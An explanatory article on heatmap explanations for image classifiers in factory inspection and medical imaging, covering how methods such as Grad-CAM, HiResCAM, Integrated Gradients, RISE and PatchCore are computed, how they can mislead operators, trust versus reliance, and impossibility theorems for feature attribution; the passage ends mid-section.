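# Heatmap explanations for operators of image-classification systems: what they reveal and how they can mislead

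## Heatmaps on the inspection screen: who sees them and why

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns each image a label, such as "faultless" or "defective". A heatmap is a coloured overlay on the image, shown alongside the label, whose intensity marks how much each region supposedly mattered to that label. Factories use classifiers to find faulty products, and hospitals use them to find signs of disease on X-rays. In both places, a person often makes the final decision on each image, and the heatmap is meant to help them. Engineers also use heatmaps to check the classifier itself.

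On an electronics line, an inspector might see a photograph of a printed circuit board on a screen, beside a reference photograph of a faultless board of the same type. The screen also shows a score of 62, on a scale from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). A blue tint covers the board except around one connector, where the colour runs from yellow to red. The inspector has about ten seconds to click "approve" or "reject", and then the next board appears.

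The scene is based on a task that Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues built with Siemens at a factory in Zug, Switzerland, and describe in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024). Workers had 35 minutes to inspect 200 boards, some of which lacked a component or had a wrong or faulty one. They knew that a score below 90 meant a defect was more likely and that the algorithm made mistakes, but they weren't told how often. The supplement to the preprint adds that workers could change a decision before submitting it, could not return to an earlier board, and saw the remaining time at the top of the screen.

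### Scores, verdicts and two kinds of error

*A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* (Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues, 2025) lists a numerical score, a yes or no, and a category as forms a classifier's output can take. In the circuit-board task, the algorithm computes a score for each board, and the system labels the board defective if the score is below a threshold of 90 and faultless otherwise. People choose the threshold. Raising it to 95 catches more defective boards but also flags more good ones, and lowering it does the reverse. If the scores of good and defective boards overlap, any threshold will miss some defective boards or flag some good ones.

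An inspection can result in a miss, where a defective item passes as good, or a false alarm, where a good item is rejected as defective. Senoner and colleagues consider misses more serious in their factory. They judge X-rays the same way, considering an overlooked lung lesion worse than an unnecessary CT scan.

Defects are usually rare, and this makes the ordinary percentage of correct decisions a poor measure. Suppose 100 boards come down the line, 90 good and 10 defective. An inspector who approves everything without looking is right 90 times and catches nothing. A second inspector catches 8 of the 10 defective boards and passes 81 of the 90 good ones. That makes 89 correct decisions, one fewer than the inspector who never looked. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by taking the mean of the share of good items passed and the share of defective items caught:

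balanced accuracy = ½ × (good items passed ÷ all good items + defective items caught ÷ all defective items)

The inspector who approves everything gets ½ × (90/90 + 0/10) = 50%, no better than tossing a coin. The one who looks gets ½ × (81/90 + 8/10) = 85%.

In this example, one more miss lowers balanced accuracy by 5 percentage points and one more false alarm lowers it by about 0.6, so a miss weighs nine times as much. The ratio depends only on how rare defects are, not on what a miss costs the factory. In the Siemens task, where 28 of the 200 boards were defective, it is about six to one. Because a miss is the costlier error, Senoner and colleagues also use the share of defective boards caught as a separate measure.

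### The operator's question and the engineer's

An operator, such as a line inspector or a radiologist reading X-rays, decides on individual items with the system's help and must judge whether each one is faulty. An engineer builds, checks or maintains the classifier or the production process, and asks whether the model is sound, including whether its verdicts will still be reliable on next month's boards, under a different lamp, or with parts from a different supplier.

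Oppermann and colleagues, who spent two years in workshops and interviews with manufacturers and technology suppliers, propose two screens that roughly match this division. An overview shows how many inspections the system has run, how the results develop over time and where something looks odd. A second screen shows a single item with its label, for a person to confirm or override. Explanations of the model's output can appear on both. Monitoring is mostly automatic, and people step in when they get an alert or decide to look something up. The group has not yet tested this scheme. In a plant that worked this way, operators would see mainly the items that the system flagged, and they would see a missed defect only if someone made a spot check.

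A heatmap can be useful to the engineer but not to the operator, or the other way round. Suppose that most defective boards in the training images carried a repair sticker, and that the classifier's score now depends on the sticker. The sticker is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training images but has nothing to do with the real property. If a heatmap has a red patch on the sticker, the engineer can spot the problem and retrain the model on better images. The operator learns that this verdict rests on nothing relevant, but still does not know whether the board works. If the red patch instead covers two empty solder pads where a capacitor should sit, the operator sees the gap and rejects the board at once. The engineer learns much less, because one sensible patch does not rule out that the sticker also affects the score.

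*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Whether the explanation accurately represents the model's reasoning is largely irrelevant for that purpose, though it may matter a great deal to someone debugging the model or predicting its behavior on new data.

### The case for showing operators a heatmap

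The argument for heatmaps on the inspection screen is that a marked region gives inspectors something to check against what they know about circuit boards, which a score of 62 alone does not. Senoner and colleagues reason that this check lets experts follow the verdict when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The heatmap does not make the algorithm itself any more accurate, since the score stays the same.

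Senoner and Feuerriegel go further in *Augmented intelligence*, an article for the World Economic Forum. They say that explanations build trust among workers who are wary of opaque algorithms, and help them know when to rely on the algorithm and when to rely on themselves. Senoner heads EthonAI, an industrial AI firm, and so has a commercial interest in the matter. The first claim can be true without the second, because workers may come to trust a system more without getting better at spotting its errors.

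For the second claim to hold, the operator must be able to see within seconds whether the marked region is faulty. Wrong verdicts must also tend to come with patches that look wrong, because a convincing patch makes a wrong verdict harder to catch. It is less clear whether the patch must fall on the region that drove the score. If it lands on a missing capacitor, the operator can reject the board whatever put it there. But an operator who overrules a verdict because "the model used the wrong part of the image" is trusting the heatmap to show what the model used, and will be misled if it doesn't.

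Some verdicts are also easier to check than others. Fok and Weld's model case of a useful explanation is a maze. A program claims that a way through exists and draws it, and a person can trace the line much faster than solve the maze. If the line runs through a wall, however, the person knows only that this route fails, and another may exist. Similarly, an operator who finds a component missing under a red patch knows that the circuit board is faulty. If the patch covers an intact connector, the board may still be bad, because the highlight may be misplaced and the real fault elsewhere. An all-blue map on a board that the classifier passed offers no spot to check, so confirming that verdict means looking over the whole board. Faulty boards that the classifier passes also have all-blue maps, except where the map happens to show a patch too weak to pull the score below the threshold. The heatmap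 therefore probably helps least with missed faults, which are the most serious error.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap is faithful to the degree that it marks what the model actually used, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often confuse the two. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input mattered to the model, and that claim can be false even when it looks reasonable. For example, a highlighted patch on the connector may seem sensible to an inspector who has seen many bad connectors, when the score actually came from a reflection at the edge of the board. They think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction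 that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the program's real reasoning.

Nobody can assess faithfulness by looking at the picture. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who already understood how the model reached its output would not need the explanation, so asking inspectors whether a heatmap looks right measures only plausibility. Researchers use indirect tests, such as erasing the marked region and seeing whether the output changes. Each test relies on its own assumptions, and the conclusions can differ between models or tasks. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still lists validating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful method and prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind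 of input.

### Reliance and trust

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, the review that set out this distinction for automated systems, describe failures in both directions. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, on the other hand, rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. For a classifier the corresponding failures are overreliance, accepting the system's wrong verdicts, and underreliance, rejecting its correct ones. Either of them can produce either inspection error:

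| Board and verdict | Operator follows the verdict | Operator overrules it |
|---|---|---|
| Good board, verdict "faultless" | Correct | False alarm through underreliance |
| Good board, verdict "defective" | False alarm through overreliance | Correct |
| Defective board, verdict "faultless" | Miss through overreliance | Correct |
| Defective board, verdict "defective" | Correct | Miss through underreliance |

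Researchers count these failures in different ways. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) follows the stricter method, in which people make their own decision before they see the classifier's verdict. Among the cases where the two differ, overreliance is the share of wrong verdicts that people switch to, and underreliance is the share of correct verdicts that they do not switch to. Recording the first decision helps show whether the classifier influenced the final one, since an inspector who approves a defective board may have missed the fault on their own. When the score is on the screen from the start, as in the Siemens task, researchers can count only how often the final decision matches the verdict.

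Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and how reliable the system is, both overall and case by case. More trust improves the match only for someone who trusts too little, and an operator whose trust matches the system's overall reliability may still be unable to tell which verdicts are wrong. Suppose a classifier is right in 90 of 100 verdicts, and an operator follows 90 of the 100 at random. On average, the operator follows 81 of the 90 correct verdicts and 9 of the 10 wrong ones, and makes 82 correct decisions. Following every verdict would have given 90. If a heatmap raises the operator's trust so that they follow 95 verdicts, still at random, correct decisions rise to 86 on average, but the operator also accepts more wrong verdicts.

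For this reason, a rise in trust, or even in the number of correct decisions, is weak evidence that a heatmap helps people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, also conclude that trust measurements do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, trace the idea of calibration to research on operators of automated systems and argue that it suits well-defined decisions with a known right answer. Circuit board inspection fits that description well, but they think researchers have stretched the idea to other fields, including medical diagnosis, without checking its assumptions.

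### What different kinds of evidence can show

Proofs and computer tests can show, without human subjects, that a heatmap method is not faithful to the model, but they cannot show that operators would make better decisions with a method that passes. Audits of particular models show that engineers have found shortcuts with the help of heatmaps, but not how often engineers find nothing or find something that is not there. Researchers can measure this in controlled tests by planting a flaw and seeing who detects it.

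Experiments on people need a comparison group. For the operator's question, the most informative comparison is with a score-only condition, in which participants see the classifier's verdict or score without a heatmap. A comparison with unaided people would mix the effect of the heatmap with the effect of the advice. Laboratory experiments with students or online volunteers allow tight control and large numbers, but their tasks may be unlike real inspection. Experiments with working inspectors and clinicians are closer to the job but usually have fewer participants. Both kinds have to separate the results for correct and wrong verdicts, or a gain from simply obeying the classifier will be mistaken for better judgement. Better decisions also do not prove that the heatmap was faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program for text that highlights random content words when its answer is right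 and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users would make better decisions with the highlights, even though the highlights would have no connection to what the model used.

Interviews and trust ratings record people's attitudes to a heatmap, including whether they like it, understand it and want to keep it. A plant manager needs to know this before buying a system. Trials that change the display, the training or the order of work address a more practical question. They test whether, when a heatmap misleads people in one arrangement, another arrangement of the same information works better.

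## How heatmaps are computed and what each formula leaves out

A heatmap is a grid of numbers, one for each pixel or patch of the image, which software turns into colours. The same red patch on a connector can appear in two different kinds of map. In an attribution map, the numbers are meant to show how much each region contributed to the classifier's output. In an anomaly map, they measure how far each region deviates from examples of good products.

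Today's inspection classifiers are usually neural networks, chains of simple calculations that turn pixel values into a score for each label. Training sets the weights, the adjustable numbers in these calculations, but there are too many for anyone to work out the reason for a classification by reading them. Attribution methods provide indirect evidence of that reason. Some calculate how sensitive the score is to each part of the image, some divide the score among the parts, and others hide parts of the image and run the network again.

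### Gradients of the score

The simplest attribution map records how much the score S would change if each pixel xᵢ became very slightly brighter. In mathematical terms, this is the gradient of the score:

value at pixel i = ∂S / ∂xᵢ

Such maps usually look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that nobody can tell in advance whether the speckle reflects how the network works or is an artefact. Their own guess is that the gradient fluctuates at very small scales. They shifted a picture by an amount too small for a person to notice, and although the network still classified it correctly, the gradient at a single pixel changed sharply. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the picture n times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

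SmoothGrad map = (1/n) × sum of the n gradient maps

The maps looked most coherent to the researchers when the noise was 10 to 20% of the pixel range, but they had no ground truth to compare the maps with. Averaging over more than about 50 noisy copies hardly changed the result. The averaged map may be easier to read, but it describes the network's response to many noisy copies of the picture, not only to the picture on the inspector's screen.

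A pixel can also matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a network that has a single input. If the input is the darkness of a scratch, the defect score rises from 0 to 1 as the darkness goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1, which is called saturation. A scratch with darkness 2 gets the full score, but making it slightly darker or lighter doesn't change the score, so the gradient is 0 and the heatmap leaves the scratch blank.

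Sundararajan and colleagues propose Integrated Gradients to deal with it. The method starts from a baseline b, an image that stands for "nothing there", such as an all-black picture, and fades it gradually into the real image x. It accumulates the gradients along the way and multiplies them by the total change in each pixel:

value at pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dα

For the scratch, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the change in darkness, 2, gives 1, the full score. The heatmap values of all the pixels always add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's, a property known as completeness.

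The choice of baseline can hide important features. The factor (xᵢ − bᵢ) is zero wherever the image has the same colour as the baseline, so with a black baseline a black burn mark gets no credit, even if the classification depends entirely on it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows that any single colour has this problem, and compares some alternatives. A blurred copy of the image favours fine texture, because blurring barely changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. A baseline of random pixels matches some of the image's pixels by chance, which leaves gaps in the map, though averaging over many random baselines reduces them.

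Completeness holds for all of these baselines, so an engineer cannot use it to choose between them. It is still useful for checking the arithmetic. If the attributions sum to a value far from the score difference, the software took too few steps along the path. Mathematicians have also shown that several lists of reasonable requirements lead to Integrated Gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each of these proofs fixes the family of methods and the path in advance.

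### Grad-CAM and a worked example

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks. Their layers slide small filters over the picture, and each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers (activations) that record how strongly some pattern occurs at each place. The grids become coarser from layer to layer. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) compute their heatmap from the last convolutional layer, where they expect channels to respond to object parts and still preserve position.

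The software first computes the gradient of the score with respect to every cell of every channel. It averages these gradients within each channel to get that channel's weight. It then multiplies each channel by its weight, adds up the results and sets negative values to zero. Finally, it enlarges the coarse grid to the size of the photograph.

weight of channel k = average over all cells of ∂S / ∂Aᵏ

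Grad-CAM map = max(0, sum over k of weightₖ × Aᵏ)

Averaging loses information about position. Suppose a network has one channel with four cells, and a final linear layer takes a weighted sum of the cells, with a separate weight for each. The channel responds to shiny edges, strongly for an intact screw at the top left of the board and weakly for a lifted pin at the bottom right.

| | Top left (screw) | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right (pin) |
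|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight in the final layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Contribution to the score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM map | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The defect score is 4, and all of it comes from the pin. In a linear layer the gradients are the weights, so their average is (0 + 0 + 0 + 4) / 4 = 1. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole channel by 1, which leaves the activations unchanged. The map therefore peaks on the screw, which contributed nothing to the score. An operator would see a misplaced highlight, even though the network had used the right part of the board.

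Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this flaw and corrected it by leaving out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

HiResCAM map = sum over k of (∂S / ∂Aᵏ × Aᵏ), cell by cell

In the example this gives 0, 0, 0 and 4, which are the actual contributions to the score.

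The problem does not arise when the network averages each channel before the final layer, a step called global average pooling. Every cell of a channel then has the same influence on the score, so the gradients are identical and averaging them loses nothing. If the network in the example averaged its channel and multiplied the result by 4, the score would be 4 × 5/4 = 5. The screw would contribute 4 points and the pin 1, as in the Grad-CAM map. ResNets and DenseNets, two common families of networks, normally have this design, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical maps for them when applied to the last convolutional layer. An engineer can therefore find out whether the flaw matters by checking which layers follow the last convolutional layer.

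Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM highlights the locations that contribute to the score for any convolutional network with a single final linear layer. For networks with several such layers, neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has this guarantee. The proof also applies to cells of the last convolutional layer, and each cell draws on an area of the photograph much larger than the patch directly beneath it. Treating a cell as if it represented only that patch is an approximation, which Draelos and Carin accept because convolutional networks usually preserve spatial relationships.

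On chest CT scans with lung abnormalities, HiResCAM showed that the model had used the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart for the same model and scans. Draelos and Carin also showed 42 online workers pairs of maps of everyday photographs, made using a ResNet that they had modified to avoid global average pooling. For most kinds of object, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be the one focused on the object, even though Grad-CAM was the less faithful method in this network.

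### Dividing up the score

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the final score and divides it among the units of the layer before, in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels, and the total stays the same throughout. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, applied it to a network that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. They used this rule to decide how much of the relevance Rⱼ of a unit j goes to its input i:

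share of i = [(1 + β) × z⁺ᵢⱼ / z⁺ⱼ − β × z⁻ᵢⱼ / z⁻ⱼ] × Rⱼ

Here z⁺ᵢⱼ and z⁻ᵢⱼ are the positive and negative amounts that input i contributed to unit j, and z⁺ⱼ and z⁻ⱼ are the totals over all inputs. Suppose a unit with relevance 1 has inputs of +3, +1 and −2. With β = 0, their shares are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. With β = 1, they are 1.5, 0.5 and −1. Both sets add up to 1, but only the second shows that an input counted against the classification. Böhle and colleagues mainly used β = 0, because higher values produce sparser maps and might suppress small damaged areas surrounded by healthy tissue.

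They say the map shows the evidence for Alzheimer's in a particular patient, whereas a gradient map shows which changes to the scan would alter the score most. But Sundararajan and colleagues show that relevance propagation can give different maps for two networks that produce identical outputs for every possible image, because the maps also depend on the networks' internal structure. An engineer who compares such maps before and after rebuilding a model may therefore see a change even though the model's behaviour is the same.

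### Hiding parts of the image

Perturbation methods don't need access to the network's internals, so they also work on a vendor's closed system that returns only a score. Occlusion is the oldest of these methods. The software covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. If the defect score drops from 0.9 to 0.3 when a grey square covers the connector, the connector gets a value of 0.6.

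Occlusion fails when the image contains redundant evidence. Suppose a board has two scratches, and either alone is enough for a defect score of 0.9. Covering either one leaves the score at 0.9, so both get a value of 0 and the map is blank.

LIME and RISE hide many regions at once. LIME divides the image into irregular segments, hides random combinations of them, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the score from the segments left visible. The map shows each segment's weight. This works well only if the network behaves roughly like a weighted sum on variations of the image, and the map can change with the segmentation and the random sample.

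RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, covers the image with thousands of random masks. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) reduces its formula to a simple average:

value at pixel i = mean score over all masked images in which pixel i is visible

For the board with two scratches, suppose each RISE mask hides each region with a probability of one half, and the score is 0.9 when at least one scratch is visible and 0.1 when neither is. The mean score over images in which either scratch is visible is 0.9. For an irrelevant pixel, the mean is ¾ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.1 = 0.7, because a quarter of the masks hide both scratches. RISE therefore marks both scratches, but their raw values are close to those of the bare board, and the contrast on the screen comes largely from rescaling.

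All three methods must replace the hidden parts with something, so the baseline problem arises again. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that multiplying an already preprocessed image by a mask implicitly fills the gaps with one constant colour. A patch of that colour may look like a defect, or like nothing in the network's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score can fall simply because the altered picture is unnatural.

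### Attention rollout for vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and mixes information between them at each layer, using attention weights that set how much each patch draws on every other. Many of these networks also have a summary token, an extra element that collects information from the patches and is used to make the final classification. Attention rollout estimates how much information from each patch reaches that token.

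Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, use it on maps of semiconductor wafers. Each layer has several parallel attention tables, which rollout averages into a single table Ā. It then mixes Ā half and half with the identity matrix I, to allow for the information that each patch carries forward unchanged, and multiplies the results across all L layers:

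Âₗ = ½ Āₗ + ½ I, and rollout = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁

The rollout heatmap is the summary token's row, arranged as a grid. Rollout does not depend on the label, so the maps for "defective" and "faultless" would be identical. The formula also leaves out everything the network does besides mixing information between patches, including the calculations that determine whether that information counts for or against a defect. Some transformers, such as the Swin family, have no summary token and keep a spatial grid to the end. Jia and colleagues use Grad-CAM for those.

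### Anomaly maps and deviation from good parts

All the methods so far need a trained classifier, and training one to recognise defects normally requires examples of those defects. Factories often have thousands of pictures of good parts but very few of each possible fault. Engineers can instead train an anomaly detector on pictures of good parts alone.

One approach trains a network to compress pictures of good parts and rebuild them. Given a scratched part, the network should rebuild it without the scratch, and the difference between the photograph x and the reconstruction x̂ becomes the anomaly map:

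value at pixel i = (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

This method can miss a scratch if the network is so good at rebuilding images that it reproduces the scratch too, leaving no difference to show. It can also mark errors all over an intact surface if the network reproduces fine texture poorly.

PatchCore, which Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, compares patches instead. It runs pictures of good parts through a network that other researchers had trained on everyday photographs, and stores a list of numbers describing each small patch and its surroundings. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) gives typical quantities for its own version. Each image yields 784 patches, so 200 to 300 training images produce some 200,000 entries, which the software thins out to a representative subset, the memory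 bank. For a new part, PatchCore measures the distance d from each patch p to the most similar entry m in the bank:

d(p) = smallest distance between p and any m in the bank

anomaly score = largest d(p) in the image

The same distances, arranged by position, form the anomaly map, which Roth and colleagues then enlarge and smooth. They also adjust the overall score according to how unusual the matching entry is among the good patches, so the peak of the displayed map tracks the score closely but not exactly.

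PatchCore, trained only on good examples, reached an AUROC of up to 99.6% on MVTec AD, a public collection of 5,354 images in 15 categories. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen defective image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. This figure is based on the score for the whole image, so it doesn't measure how well the red patches outline the defects.

Unlike an attribution map, an anomaly map is part of the detection itself. Grad-CAM explains a score that the classifier has already computed by other means, and it can highlight the wrong place. In PatchCore, the most deviant patch produces the score. If the peak sits on a harmless reflection, the operator knows that the reflection raised the alarm. The part may still be defective, because the second most deviant patch may also be above the threshold and may show a real crack.

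An anomaly map does not show which deviations matter. If the good parts in training had no repair stickers, a sticker turns red even on a board that works perfectly. An attribution map marks the same sticker only if the classifier's score depends on it. A red sticker is therefore evidence of a gap in the training pictures if it appears on an anomaly map, and of a possible shortcut if it appears on an attribution map.

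PatchCore can also miss faults that an inspector would find obvious. It compares each patch with patches from anywhere on good parts, which makes it less sensitive to how the part lies under the camera. But if a capacitor is missing and the bare spot looks like bare spots elsewhere on good boards, every patch may have a close match.

A heatmap's name does not always make clear how it was computed. Roth and colleagues mention that some anomaly detectors locate defects with attribution methods such as Grad-CAM. The heatmaps from these detectors are attribution maps, so the reasoning about PatchCore's peak does not apply to them.

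### Speed, detail and current use

Heatmap methods differ in how long they take to compute a map, which determines whether an operator can see it during inspection. They also differ in the smallest area to which they assign a separate value.

| Method | Computation for one image | Smallest unit of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | One forward and one backward pass | Pixel |
| SmoothGrad | About 50 forward and backward passes | Pixel |
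| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 gradient calculations, according to Sundararajan and colleagues | Pixel |
| Grad-CAM, HiResCAM | One forward and a partial backward pass | Cell of the last layer, for example in a 14 × 14 grid |
| Relevance propagation | One forward pass and one backward sweep | Pixel |
| Occlusion | One forward pass per covered position | Covering patch |
| LIME | One forward pass per random combination | Image segment |
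| RISE | 4,000 forward passes in Jia and colleagues' study | Cell of a coarse mask, for example 8 × 8 |
| Attention rollout | One forward pass | Patch |
| PatchCore | One forward pass and a search of the memory bank | Patch, for example in a 28 × 28 grid |

If a forward pass takes 5 milliseconds and the computer runs them one at a time, 4,000 passes take 20 seconds. The circuit-board inspector in Zug had about ten seconds per board. Jia and colleagues therefore suggest RISE for checking a system offline, and faster methods for maps that operators see while they work.

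*Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* (2025), a review of 75 industrial and medical studies, describes methods such as Grad-CAM and relevance propagation as fast enough for near real-time inspection but coarse, and LIME and RISE as more detailed but slower and less robust. RISE is not always more detailed, though. With 8 × 8 masks on an image 256 pixels wide, it works in cells of 32 pixels, which are coarser than those of a 14 × 14 Grad-CAM map of the same image.

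Grad-CAM is common in recent inspection research. Jia and colleagues describe one group working on wafer defects that combines it with Integrated Gradients and occlusion, and another that pairs it with LIME. They criticize such studies for presenting the maps as illustrations without testing whether the marked pixels drive the prediction. PatchCore is also still used five years after its publication, as the starting point for the 2026 memory-bank study.

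### From numbers to colours

The same numbers can produce very different pictures. The most consequential choice is probably the scale. Software often stretches each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

displayed value = (value − lowest value in this image) / (highest value − lowest value in this image)

If each heatmap has its own colour scale, a peak of 0.02 on a good part looks as red as a peak of 0.9 on a bad one. An operator sees a red patch on nearly every item and cannot tell from its colour whether it means anything. A faultless board gets an all-blue map only if all boards share the same scale.

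A fixed colour scale may make faint but real defects hard to see, and it requires values that are comparable between images. For an anomaly map, the designer can set the colour to change at the threshold for rejecting a part. Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation also give comparable values, because these add up to a score or a score difference. Böhle and colleagues put all their brain maps on one scale, and healthy people's scans still showed some relevance for Alzheimer's, because the network rarely gives a score of exactly zero.

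A few extreme pixels can distort the colour scale in the opposite way. Smilkov and colleagues found that such pixels may leave the rest of the map almost entirely black, and recommend capping values at the 99th percentile. The cap gives the top 1% of pixels the same brightest colour, so the map can no longer show differences among them. In a 224 × 224 image, that is about 500 pixels, which would cover a square about 22 pixels wide if they lay together.

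Enlarging a coarse grid makes it look more precise than it is. If a photograph shows a board 14 centimetres wide, each cell of a 14 × 14 Grad-CAM map covers a square centimetre, which may hold several components. Interpolation blends the cells into a smooth patch of colour with a distinct peak, but the peak's exact position between two components means very little.

Formulas also differ in how they treat evidence against the verdict. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. Once each map is scaled to its own maximum, an image with one region contributing +5 and another contributing −4 looks the same as an image with one region contributing +1 and no evidence against the verdict. If all the contributions are negative, Grad-CAM produces a blank map, which an operator may take to mean that nothing is wrong. Some gradient maps display absolute values, so evidence for and against a defect appears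 in the same colour.

A heatmap's meaning also depends on which label it explains. Jia and colleagues compute their maps for whichever label the classifier chose. On an inspection screen, red would then mark suspicious regions when the verdict is "defective" and reassuring ones when it is "faultless". Böhle and colleagues explain the disease label in every case, so strong colour always means evidence of disease. Colour conventions also vary, sometimes within a single figure. In one by Selvaraju and colleagues, red marks the evidence in the Grad-CAM panels and blue marks it in the occlusion panels beside them.

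Finally, an overlay can hide the defect that the operator needs to see, especially a hairline crack under opaque red. Making the overlay transparent helps, but the photograph then shows through and can make the map seem to have structure that it lacks. Jia and colleagues found that, for one of their networks, Grad-CAM maps seemed to differ between defect types when laid over the wafer pictures. Removing the background revealed nearly the same blob in the upper-left corner of every wafer, whatever the type of defect.

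### Where, but not what

Even a perfectly faithful map on a sensible scale shows only where the evidence is, not what it is. If the red patch covers a connector, the reason may be a bent pin, a tarnished surface, an unfamiliar brand or a missing part. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that their map can locate a cat without making clear why the network chose "tiger cat". They multiply it by a finer gradient map to bring out details such as stripes, but Draelos and Carin cite a test in which this combination still looked convincing after researchers had randomised the network's weights. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) extends RISE to colour, but not to shape, texture or absence. An operator has to work out the reason by looking at the part, and may settle on a fault that did not affect the score.

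Heatmaps also do not show how regions combine to produce a score. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of two inputs. Suppose a defect score works this way for a gap in a solder joint, with strength 1, and a discoloured area beside it, with strength 3. The score is 1, and it would be 0 if either fault were absent. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero assigns 1 to the gap and 0 to the discolouration. A method from economics, which averages over the orders in which the two faults could appear, assigns ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues say it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. Occlusion assigns 1 to each, because covering either fault reduces the score to 0. The first map highlights only the gap and the other two highlight both faults, but none shows that the score requires both.

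## Proofs and computer tests of whether a heatmap follows the model

A heatmap formula can leave out something important in principle and still give usable maps for the network on a particular inspection line. To find out whether maps follow the network, some researchers have proved theorems about whole classes of methods. Others have run experiments, scrambling the network to see whether the map changes or deleting the highlighted pixels to see whether the score falls.

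### The impossibility theorems

Suppose an engineer suspects that a classifier relies on a repair sticker, and looks up the sticker's value on an Integrated Gradients map. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the engineer can't safely conclude from a value of zero that the classifier ignores the sticker, or from a high positive value that a darker sticker would raise the defect score.

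Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the score difference from the baseline. It is linear if, when the score is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, each feature gets the value it would get if its term were the whole model. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages over the orders in which features could appear.

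The proof also assumes that the feature can vary within some range around its present value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside that range. In addition, the family of possible models must include functions made of a few straight pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition if they use the common ReLU unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

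In a simple example, a model's only input is the darkness of a spot on the board, from 0 to 10. The spot in the photograph has darkness 8, and the baseline is 0. Because there is only one input, completeness requires the spot's heatmap value to equal the score at 8 minus the score at 0.

| Model | Score at 0 (baseline) | Score at 7 | Score at 8 (photograph) | Score at 9 | Value of the spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
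| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |

The heatmap gives the spot the same value in models A, B and C, even though making the spot slightly darker raises the score in A, lowers it in B and doesn't change it in C. Model D behaves exactly like A around the photograph, but the spot gets a value of 0 in D because D has a different score at the distant baseline. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs because it determines the value of any feature whose effect is separate from the others.

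Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on any rule for telling two kinds of behaviour apart by the attribution value alone. Suppose a rule gives the answer "rising" with probability p whenever the value is 0.5. It is right about model A with probability p and right about model B with probability 1 − p, which add up to 1. The theorem establishes the same limit for every rule and every pair of behaviours:

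sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Here sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities that the rule is right about the model of each kind that it is most likely to get wrong. Tossing a coin also gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1.

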